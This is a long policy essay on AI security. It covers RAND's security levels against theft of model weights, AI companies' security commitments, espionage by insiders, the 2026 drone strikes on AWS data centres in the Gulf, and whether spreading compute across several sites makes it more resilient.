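Strict security slows research in many small ways. Researchers have to wait for permission to run an experiment or use a tool, and they may not be able to export large amounts of data, in case it reveals too much about a model's weights. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that these limits may especially hinder interpretability research, a kind of safety work that studies what happens inside a model and could help people monitor it.

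Aschenbrenner replies in *Lock Down the Labs* that America would do better to move at 90% speed and keep its lead than to move at full speed and have everything stolen. Suppose American companies make 100 units of progress a year and a rival would make 70 without theft. If the rival steals everything, the American lead does not grow. If security stops all theft but slows the Americans to 90, the lead grows by 20 units a year. If it slows them to 70, the lead again does not grow. How much slowdown is worth accepting therefore depends on how far behind the rival would be without theft, and that gap may be smaller than Aschenbrenner assumed. Edison considers the continued strength of open models a problem for the essay's geopolitical argument, partly because a rival can use them without stealing anything.

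The arithmetic also assumes that the rival's effort stays the same. Electricity use would reveal a government project, and Harris and Harris expect China to respond by speeding up and trying to disrupt it. But they argue that China is already racing about as hard as it can. Johnson's account partly supports this, but the scattered data centres suggest that China could do a good deal more.

Secrecy can reveal that a project exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the two countries must be working on a bomb. If several hundred well-known AI researchers stopped posting online and sold their houses, Chinese intelligence could infer without a spy that they had joined a secret project.

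### Who would be in charge

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a superintelligence would be a weapon, and that elected governments with courts and constitutions should control weapons. He calls it reckless to let a chief executive have such power, and he has a point, since outsiders have few ways to stop a company's leaders from misusing a system that nobody else has seen. But a secret project could give the same power to a president and a few officials, who would also command the army and the police. He replies that courts and the Constitution have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, but they have never had to restrain a government that could replace its soldiers and civil servants with obedient machines.

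Harris and Harris take this danger seriously. One researcher told them that the group in control at OpenAI might shrink to its president, Greg Brockman, as AI takes over the work. They propose requiring several people to approve major decisions, as with nuclear weapons. They also propose a power to halt development, legal protection for whistleblowers and direct contact between overseers and technical staff. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out seven safety features for a project under direct government control. These safeguards would be much easier to build in at the start than to add once a small group had the technology.

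Oversight and secrecy conflict, because every overseer is another person who could leak. Vice-President Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. Aschenbrenner wants to avoid a repeat and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. In *AI 2027*, only 200 company staff and 50 government officials know what the best model can do in early 2027, according to a note by Kokotajlo and Lifland. The group includes several spies but nobody from Congress or the courts.

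## The RAND plan for securing AI companies against foreign states

An AI company could adopt much of the security of a guarded state laboratory without becoming one. The most developed plan for doing so began with *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) worked out what it would take to stop different kinds of attacker from copying a frontier model. The plan has draft specifications for doors, chips and background checks, whereas nobody ever published a design for Sutskever's bunker. Security engineers from the AI companies helped develop the specifications.

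### How RAND built its scale

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. (They give 31 in their conclusion, but their breakdown adds up to 32.) They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, ranging from password cracking and bribery to an armed break-in and a military takeover. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it on a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are still secret. Readers cannot check the secret cases, but leaving them out would have made states look less capable than they are.

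The experts then helped to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight methods were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. Each security level is the protection needed to stop one class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
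| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Guarded data centres, no weights on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a security team of about 100 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

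Each level includes everything below it. RAND also wants two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. It defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels, but they disagreed so widely about the top that the upper end of the scale is informed guesswork. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state agencies.

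RAND wrote that the critical measures for SL5 "may take significant time (e.g., five years)", which would mean 2029 if counted from 2024. Five years is the best-known number from the report, but RAND gave it as an example, with no calculation behind it. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the summary of a talk, gives much the same figure without the "e.g.". RAND was firmer in saying that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

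RAND studied only theft, and when it considered states, it mostly assumed that a foreign state would copy the model weights in secret. It warned that weights would be much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. The plan would be less useful to a company that feared its own government, as Sutskever may have.

### What SL5 asks for

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is turning RAND's outline into a standard. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion to spend on a single operation.

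Their draft puts every computer that can reach the protected models in a sealed "red zone". The zone follows many of the rules for a SCIF, the kind of facility where Aschenbrenner wanted researchers to work. Its walls are soundproof, and it has windows only if safety codes require them. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, from which a skilled listener can recover data. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, which would have stopped the man who followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

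The network inside has no connection to the internet. The weights sit in a smaller network within it, called a weight enclave, which runs only software that staff have tested and digitally signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, which works because model weights are so large. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model over a fast office connection in about 15 minutes, but would need almost 300 years at 400 kilobytes an hour, a limit RAND uses as an example. RAND advises planners to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less, since a compressed or partial copy may work well enough, but copying a tenth would still take almost 30 years.

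Isolating a network from the internet does not fully protect it. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had no internet connection when the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged its centrifuges. But Stuxnet's makers only had to get a small program in, whereas someone stealing weights has to get a very large file out. The limit on outgoing data therefore protects against theft much better than against sabotage.

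The chips would have to resist tampering, run only signed code and keep the weights encrypted except while computing with them. Current chips do not fully meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and manufacturers generally do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks.

Staff would be divided into five tiers by access. Everyone would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. People in the upper tiers would also have to give notice of travel, and both they and their referees would be interviewed. The few who look after the model weights would accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

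RAND's own SL5 measures include security guards and counterintelligence support for everyone who handles sensitive material, to make it harder for spies to threaten or extort them. Some ordinary researchers would then get the kind of protection that companies are publicly known to buy for their top executives. The draft allows offices in places such as San Francisco to join the network over encrypted links if they meet the same rules, so SL5, unlike Aschenbrenner's project, would not necessarily move anyone to the desert.

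### Why the work has to start early

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found that some security features have to be built into a data centre from the start. Adding security features later is even harder with chips, because the features have to be in the design before it goes to the factory.

The Task Force therefore wants companies to build the parts with long lead times now and be able to switch on the rest within six months. This is a sensible answer to uncertainty about AGI, because a company would pay for walls and chips it might not need but could put off the measures that slow its researchers down. However, it could postpone those measures indefinitely, since there would always be a competitor to worry about.

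In a talk in May 2025, Thiergart said the aim was to make SL5 available within three years. By March 2026 the target was 2028 or 2029. Hassabis expects AGI in that period, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by then. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research, even though the standard's main purpose is to protect companies at that stage.

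At a workshop in July 2026, the US standards agency NIST heard talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the Task Force's draft and a framework from the government's own AI centre (NIST, 2026). NIST has also published a draft analysis of AI data centre security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's alert, says the draft offers basic recommendations.

In an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, RAND researchers proposed that the government start with small pilot sites and then build full SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. They argued that companies will not spend enough by themselves, because a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and may fall behind competitors that spend less.

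One part of the design conflicts with protecting compute by spreading it across sites. Each weight enclave has to fit in one building, and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. A company that followed the draft could be better protected against spies but more dependent on a single site, and so more exposed to a missile attack.

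### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has gone furthest in promising protection against states, but it has also loosened its promises most visibly. Its security standards use its own AI safety levels (ASLs), which do not match RAND's numbered levels. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 standard, which Anthropic introduced with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That same month, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND counts protection from insiders as a central purpose of SL3, so ASL-3 seems to fall short of SL3 on this point.

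The next standard, ASL-4, was supposed to stop states from stealing weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* called this promise not really credible without a more detailed plan. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which had previously committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it would otherwise fall behind. It also cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible.

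Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the old policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if its competitors made none. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained. Each has a point, since a lone pause would do little good if a competitor with worse security carried on, but no company will act if each waits for the others.

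Anthropic now publishes security goals in a roadmap that it can revise. It began two ambitious security research projects in April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which omits some details to avoid helping attackers. In the goals dated 5 May, Anthropic (2026) was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". This doubt is serious because isolated networks are the core of SL5 and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the Task Force's draft.

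The other two companies had promised less when outsiders compared their plans in 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and the highest level it planned was SL4, for AI that could fully automate AI research. The IFP essay found no concrete security commitments from OpenAI, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

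*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the frontier companies are at roughly SL3. It also lists lapses, including unauthorised access in April 2026 to Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, though using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* estimates that the companies are at least several years from even a minimal SL5. Both estimates come from outsiders with partial information. For example, IAPS notes that OpenAI decided not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone.

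### Spies, and the people hired to find them

AI companies have known for years that they might attract spies. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls an FBI agent telling a staff meeting, sometime between October 2022 and May 2023, that Anthropic was probably already a target of several foreign intelligence agencies. Vendrov wrote little down at the time and gives only the gist of what people said, so his account is weak evidence of what the FBI knew but reasonable evidence that staff heard the warning.

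Theft by insiders is better documented. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Prosecutors said he copied files to a personal account for about a year while working with Chinese companies. He also had a colleague scan his badge so that he appeared to be in the office while he was in China. None of this required the resources of a state, and SL3 measures might well have detected it.

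In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where the superintelligence team works. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, but the companies confirmed some details. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly and monitors insider risk, and told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities.

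Few software engineers know how intelligence agencies recruit, but former intelligence officers do. Suspicious behaviour is still hard to recognise. Vendrov describes a long, strange phone call with a man who said he had professional training in getting people to talk to him. The man may have been a spy, or just an odd person interested in AI. Vendrov considered reporting the call to Anthropic's security team, but did not because he didn't think he had revealed anything confidential.

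### What it would cost researchers

RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most. In a weight enclave, for example, researchers would have to submit each program for testing and signing before running it, so they could not type a line of code, look at the result and try another. Many experiments could run elsewhere on the isolated network, but interpretability research usually needs access to the weights.

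Protecting ideas would be more intrusive than protecting weights, because a company can guard weights largely by restricting machines but has to restrict people to guard ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scheme to research discoveries and found 44 ways to steal them. At the top two levels, the restrictions could include limits on remote work, travel and communication, and researchers would know only about their own part of the work.

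Vetting would fall hardest on foreign staff. The Task Force's tiers depend on a person's access rather than nationality, but someone with parents in Shanghai has more foreign contacts to declare. American law also restricts how far private employers can treat people differently because of national origin. The IFP essay suggests that tighter screening may need exceptions to employment law, and cites the nuclear industry as a precedent.

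Most people who came under suspicion would be innocent. In a company of 2,000 with five spies, checks that flagged 80% of spies and 5% of everyone else would flag four spies and about 100 loyal employees. If the checks treated Chinese relatives as a warning sign, many of those 100 would be Chinese, and their colleagues would notice. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after a government campaign against Chinese espionage, and reported in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023) that about 60% had thought about leaving the country. Some of those who left might work for a rival, as Qian Xuesen did.

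Suspicion can also make a company less secure. A security team most needs to hear from employees whose families are under pressure from a foreign state, but those employees will stay silent if speaking up means losing their jobs. Promising them help and other work at the same pay might protect the weights better than another questionnaire.

### Terrorists or superpowers

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that keeping advanced AI from terrorists and guarding against insiders matters more than keeping it from superpowers. There is a good case for this. China can train powerful models of its own, and other states can threaten it with retaliation if it misuses them. A terrorist group can't train such models and would worry little about retaliation. The best-known leaks of model weights also fit the argument, since Meta's LLaMA in 2023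 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024 both seem to have leaked through people with authorised access.

One reply is that the thief may not protect a stolen model well. If China copied an American model and stored it at SL2, criminals could steal it from China, however strong the original company's defences were. Some states also fall between the two categories. North Korea is not a superpower, but RAND cites estimates that it spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. SL3 would probably not stop a determined North Korean effort.

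The two sides could agree on most of the work, because each RAND level includes the ones below it. A company has to deal with criminals and disgruntled employees before it can claim to stop a state. RAND advises companies to get each level working well before moving to the next, but to start early on anything that takes years. The two sides disagree mainly about those slow and expensive items, such as shielded buildings and special chips, which are much easier to justify if a stolen model would save China years of work than if it would save only a few months.

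## The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres and proposals to defend compute

RAND's plan was written to prevent theft, and most of it would not protect a data centre from a drone. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which fired missiles and drones in response at Gulf states that host American forces. At about 4:30 pm local time the next day, something hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In its first notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, AWS mentioned only "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire". Firefighters shut off power to the building and its generators, and AWS expected to restore connections within several hours.

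AWS soon confirmed that drones had hit two of its sites in the UAE and that another had come down near a third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and the power supply, and putting out the fires caused water damage. The sites had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but Chan (2026) pointed out in *Iran's revenge* that companies install these to keep out intruders rather than missiles.

AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three "availability zones", which are separate clusters of buildings no more than 100 kilometres apart. A customer who keeps copies in several zones can normally carry on if one fails. *Now Open*, AWS's 2019 announcement of the Bahrain region, presented the region's three zones as a way to keep a business running through a disaster. But the war damaged several zones at once. By 2 March two of the three zones in the UAE were badly impaired,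 according to the AWS notices collected in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, and some services in the third were failing because they relied on the other two. Kong's status page *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) records an attempt to move a software service from the UAE to Bahrain, where essential AWS services were not responding either.

The disruption reached businesses, financial institutions and government bodies, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). AWS urged customers to move their work to other parts of the world, and some suppliers passed on the same advice. On 26 March, Palo Alto Networks recommended leaving Bahrain for Europe or India (*Prisma Access*, 2026). On 1 April, an Iranian strike damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain again, according to a single source who spoke to the Financial Times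 (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). AWS later confirmed that it had lost a second zone there in April and that the whole region had then gone offline.

AWS's estimate of the recovery time grew from several hours on 1 March to at least a day for Bahrain on 2 March, and to several months for both regions on 30 April. On 3 September databases in Bahrain still could not run, be changed or be moved elsewhere, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). On 15 September AWS said it could not restore anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. According to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), most customers had already moved, and AWS plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

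Iran may have struck Bahrain a third time. On 21 July, after a ceasefire collapsed, the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure there with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify this (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). AWS's Bahrain region had been offline for more than three months by then, so such a strike would not explain the outage. It could explain why AWS went from expecting a recovery to giving up on the data, but in its own account AWS mentions only the damage in March and April.

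### Cloud sites and AI sites

These were general cloud sites. AWS listed storage, databases, rented servers and other ordinary services as impaired, and nobody has reported a frontier training run at any of the sites. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, describes the strikes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on "AI-capable" data centres. That term is broad, since almost any large cloud site can run some AI software.

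The Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that an Iranian news agency gave the aim of the Bahrain drone strike as "to identify the role of these centers" in enemy military and intelligence work. Neither explanation concerns a race for advanced AI. The strikes are therefore good evidence that a state at war will hit commercial data centres, but they lend little support to the fear behind Sutskever's bunker, that governments will target AI because it is about to become decisive.

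Amazon's customers copied their data and software to another continent and rented servers there. The developer of a frontier model might not have that option. If it lost 100,000 of the newest chips during training, it could still have a copy of the unfinished model somewhere safe, but it would struggle to find another 100,000 chips to continue training. Fewer people would notice the loss at first, because a model in training has no users yet.

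Iran came closest to threatening a frontier AI company in April, when its armed forces released a video that called Stargate UAE a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Stargate UAE is a $30 billion cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). No strike on Stargate UAE has been reported. By September OpenAI had not signed a lease at the larger campus that includes Stargate UAE, although it had been expected to take a fifth of the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war is an obvious possible reason, though there may be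 others.

Iran also named 18 technology companies as legitimate military targets. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, note that the list included many of the largest data centre owners. They also report damage to an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and argue that data centres appeal to attackers because one strike harms both the owner and everyone who depends on the facility.

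### Why a large AI data centre is exposed

A traditional data centre may draw about 20 megawatts. Vogt and Kollars expect a single training run to need up to a gigawatt soon, 50 times as much. One planned campus in Montana covers 13,000 acres, almost the area of Manhattan. The owner of a site like that has to apply for permits long before the site is visible.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, and AI equipment concentrates that heat, since a rack of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers. The cooling equipment needs outside air or water, so some of it has to be outdoors, as does much of the equipment that brings in the power. A strong building around the chips might therefore protect them from an attack but still leave them unusable for months, because essential machinery outside could be destroyed.

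Much of the infrastructure a data centre depends on is outside its fence. Its electricity comes over power lines that someone else owns, and its water often comes from a small municipal utility with few computer specialists. According to the American Security Project, hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guards forced the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, to operate a system by hand in November 2023. The attack did not affect a data centre, but many other utilities use controllers similar to those attacked.

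Replacing large electrical parts can take longer than repairing the building. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* gives the wait for a transformer as more than two years in one passage and more than four in another, possibly because the passages refer to transformers of different sizes. Only two American factories can make the large transformers that the most important data centres need. China produces over 70% of the world's transformer steel, so an American company might need Chinese materials to recover from a Chinese attack.

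### Spare parts, guards and air defence

One proposed defence is to keep spare transformers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants the US government to stockpile important grid parts and help pay for new factories. A spare could pay for itself by shortening one outage by a day or two. A large transformer costs several million dollars, while a site like Stargate UAE would waste about $16 million each idle day if it cost $30 billion and lasted five years. But the largest transformers are very heavy to move, and manufacturers build them for particular sites, so a national stockpile would work well only if data centres agreed on a few standard designs. American utilities already share some spares, but not enough to end the long waits for transformers.

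A company can also generate its own electricity. A proposed campus in Utah would have a nine-gigawatt gas power station with its own pipeline, and some operators are building their own substations. This protects a site from failures elsewhere on the grid, but it helps less during a fire at the site itself. When an AWS site in the UAE caught fire, firefighters shut off the power, including the generators. A private power station and its pipeline also need to be defended.

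Companies have adopted guards more widely than any other measure. Operators have also been asking about biometric checkpoints, and a few have bought robot dogs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Such measures suit the United States, where the American Security Project considers a physical attack by Americans more likely than one by a foreign state. It reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment. Guards would do less to stop employees, and the same report cites industry surveys that found breaches by insiders five times as common as breaches by outsiders.

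The report estimates that closing the gaps in cyber and physical defences would cost an extra $2 billion by 2030. Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, so the industry could easily afford this. However, the report's source for the $2 billion is a commercial guide to data centre construction costs, so the figure is best read as a guess. It is surely too low to include missile defence. The report estimates that "AI compute generation" needs an extra $500 billion or more in investment.

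Private companies can use cameras and radar to spot drones, but American law generally forbids them to jam drones or shoot them down, because a jammer can disrupt other people's signals and a falling drone can kill someone. Jamming doesn't work against a drone that does not need a radio link. The UAE has fewer legal obstacles, and three people told Reuters that the redesign of its AI campus includes jamming equipment and interceptors for both drones and missiles.

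Air defence by a national military is the only measure here that could stop a missile before it arrived, but it doesn't stop every attack. The UAE had modern American air defences when the war began, yet drones got through to two AWS sites. A defence that stopped 95% of 40 drones would let two through, and two were enough to disable most of an AWS region. Defence can also cost far more than attack, since a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and the simpler kinds of attack drone cost tens of thousands of dollars. Cheaper interceptors narrow this gap, but they are mostly useless against ballistic missiles.

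Interceptors are also scarce in wartime, so a government would have to decide that a data centre deserved a battery more than a city, a port or an airfield did. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, observes that the United States has not made that decision for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield. Balents thinks extending the shield to AI data centres is the logical next step. Some strategists object that a rival could see such protection as preparation for dominance and could attack before it was finished.

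Companies can do little on their own against a serious air attack. Brian Levine, a former Justice Department prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that there is a "minimal number of things" a data centre can do about a bomb dropped by an F-16.

### Burial and military land

The UAE is considering putting some data centres underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a decision or what the changes would cost, although the headline of Warner (2026), *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, makes the plan sound settled. Companies in the United States, China and Europe already run data centres in old mines, Cold War bunkers and caves.

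Burying a data centre under rock and concrete protects its chips and stored data well but does much less to keep it running, because a gigawatt of power still has to get in and a gigawatt of heat has to get out. The openings, cables and cooling equipment stay at or near the surface. Burial therefore suits a small site that holds irreplaceable data, such as military records, much better than a large training cluster. A vault with copies of everything stored in AWS's Bahrain region would have saved the data that AWS lost, but it would not have kept the region running.

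The UAE is also likely to use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling. Blast-resistant walls would help against a near miss like the first strike in Bahrain, but would not survive a direct hit from a large missile. A designer can add these walls to later phases of a project without redesigning the whole project. The first phase of the Emirati campus is expected to continue with some extra protection, and G42 says work is progressing as planned.

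Data centres built on military land can use the guards, fences and restricted airspace already there. In October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to lease land for AI data centres at five of its bases, and the Department of Energy had already chosen four of its own sites for similar projects. The main attraction was fast access to land and power, and security was a secondary benefit.

Putting a data centre on a military base makes sense in peacetime, because saboteurs would struggle to get in. In a war between states, though, a base is one of the first places an enemy will attack, as happened at Al Dhafra. Being on a base can also weaken a data centre's legal protection. Under the usual test in the law of war, a civilian building becomes a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite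 military advantage. Balents argues that mixing commercial and military work in one data centre has become a liability for this reason. Iran may not have cared about the law, but it cited military work to justify its strikes. A company that wants its data centre to count as civilian should keep it away from bases and rent no space in it to the armed forces, which would mean giving up some large contracts.

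### Several smaller sites instead of one

The Emirati campus was to occupy 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi and draw five gigawatts. Four people told Reuters that it will now probably become a network of data centres around the country. The Pentagon's next cloud contract also spreads computing over several tiers, so that some of it can work close to a battlefield. The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants American data centres in more regions, so that no single disaster or attack can paralyse the country's decision-making.

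Whether dispersal helps depends on what the chips are used for. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose a company can put all its chips at one site or divide them equally among five. Each site independently has a 10% chance of being knocked out during the year.

With one site, the company has a 90% chance of keeping everything and a 10% chance of losing everything, whereas with five it could also lose some sites and keep the others.

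| Sites knocked out | Chance | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 100% |
| One | 33% | 80% |
| Two | 7% | 60% |
| Three or more | 0.9% | 40% or less |

On average the company keeps 90% of its capacity either way, but with five sites it has a 92% chance of keeping at least 80% and a one in 100,000 chance of losing everything. This is a clear improvement for a company that serves users, because if a site fails, the service continues with slower answers or limits on how many questions people can ask.

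A training run that needs all five sites at once, however, is interrupted if any one of them is lost. If each site has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance of an interruption is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, roughly four times the risk at a single site. Each site's risk would have to fall to about 2% to bring the chance of an interruption back down to 10%. Smaller sites might be less tempting targets, but they are unlikely to be five times safer, especially as the company would have to divide its guards and interceptors among them.

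An interruption to a training run matters much less if the developer has saved a checkpoint, which is a stored copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume the run. Suppose a 90-day run loses one of its five sites on day 60. Without a checkpoint, the developer has to start again and loses 60 days of work, but if it has saved one every hour at another site, it loses at most an hour. If the software can then continue on four sites, the last 30 days of work take 37.5 days, a delay of about a week.

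A developer with only one site could keep its checkpoints elsewhere, but would have nowhere to load them if that site were lost. If replacing the site took a year, the 10% risk would delay the run by about 36 days on average. Under the same assumptions, the five-site developer would lose about four days on average if any losses fell on day 60 and the run continued on the remaining sites. Five sites would therefore mean more interruptions but much less delay. This advantage disappears if the run needs all five sites to continue.

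Spare capacity helps in that case. If the company builds a sixth site of the same size and keeps it free, there is still a 41% chance that at least one of the original five will fail, but the run can move to the spare. The chance that fewer than five of the six are working is about 11%, almost the same as the risk at a single large site. This requires a fifth more hardware, and no company wants to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. The company could use the sixth site to serve customers and take it over for training in an emergency, if the customers' contracts allowed this.

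The weakest part of the example is its assumption that sites fail independently, which did not hold in the Gulf. AWS had designed its zones so that a fire or power cut in one would not affect the others, but strikes in the same war hit several zones in both countries. If a single war could knock out all five sites, five would be no safer than one. The UAE is about the size of Austria and entirely within range of Iranian missiles, so spreading a campus around the country would help against a few stray drones but much less against months of bombardment. A copy in Europe would be safer, although the Emirati government may not want one there if it wants to control its own data.

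Dividing a training run among distant sites is also difficult, because the chips must repeatedly combine their results and waste time if the links between them are slow. It is possible, and Google reported that it trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. However, each checkpoint sent to another site is another copy of the weights to guard.

The American Security Project supports full duplication, in which a second set of power, cooling and AI hardware is kept ready to replace the first. For Stargate UAE, this would cost roughly another $30 billion. The report also estimates that only about 1% of data centre space is available to rent, and that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 had stalled by May 2026, mostly for lack of power. With capacity this scarce, almost every company will use a new site to do more work rather than keep it in reserve.

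### Critical infrastructure status

The US government recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and communications, and gives each a lead agency. AI data centres have no sector of their own and fall partly under several others. The American Security Project therefore wants to make them the seventeenth sector, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with minimum security standards and a duty to report incidents. The president could add a sector without Congress by amending a 2024 memorandum.

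A new legal status for data centres would settle who was in charge after an attack, though it would not stop a drone. It could also reveal how often people break into data centres, which operators rarely have to disclose now. It could make background checks compulsory for staff with access to AI data centres, which no general federal rule currently requires. The main limit is agency staffing. CISA had begun to study how a data centre failure might spread to hospitals and other services, but the work stopped during a partial government shutdown that was in its third month by the end of April.

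Experts pressed for more federal action at a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on 29 April. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said that the resilience of data centres deserved as much attention as the debate over building them. Bloomberg Government reported the next day that the administration had given no sign of wanting new security rules for data centres. In June, the American Security Project was still asking for the proposed seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. Britain gave data centres critical infrastructure status in September 2024. In the United States, large technology companies still mostly decide for themselves how well to protect their buildings.

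The Foreign Policy Research Institute goes further, proposing to designate the most important clusters as "National Compute Nodes". These would get physical defences comparable to those of major ports and air bases, and priority for transformers, fibre-optic routes and electricity. The armed forces already rent commercial computing, so the public has an interest in keeping some of these sites running. But giving them priority for transformers would make others wait longer, possibly including a hospital or a town recovering from a storm. The proposal would be easier to defend if it covered only the computing that public services and the armed forces need, and left companies to pay for protecting the rest.

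## Mutual sabotage as a deterrent, and the case against hardening data centres

Air defences, burial and spare sites would all make a data centre's work harder to stop, but they could also make an attack more likely, according to a theory set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025. The paper also treats terrorists and insiders as a more pressing threat to AI companies than superpowers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which prepares training data.

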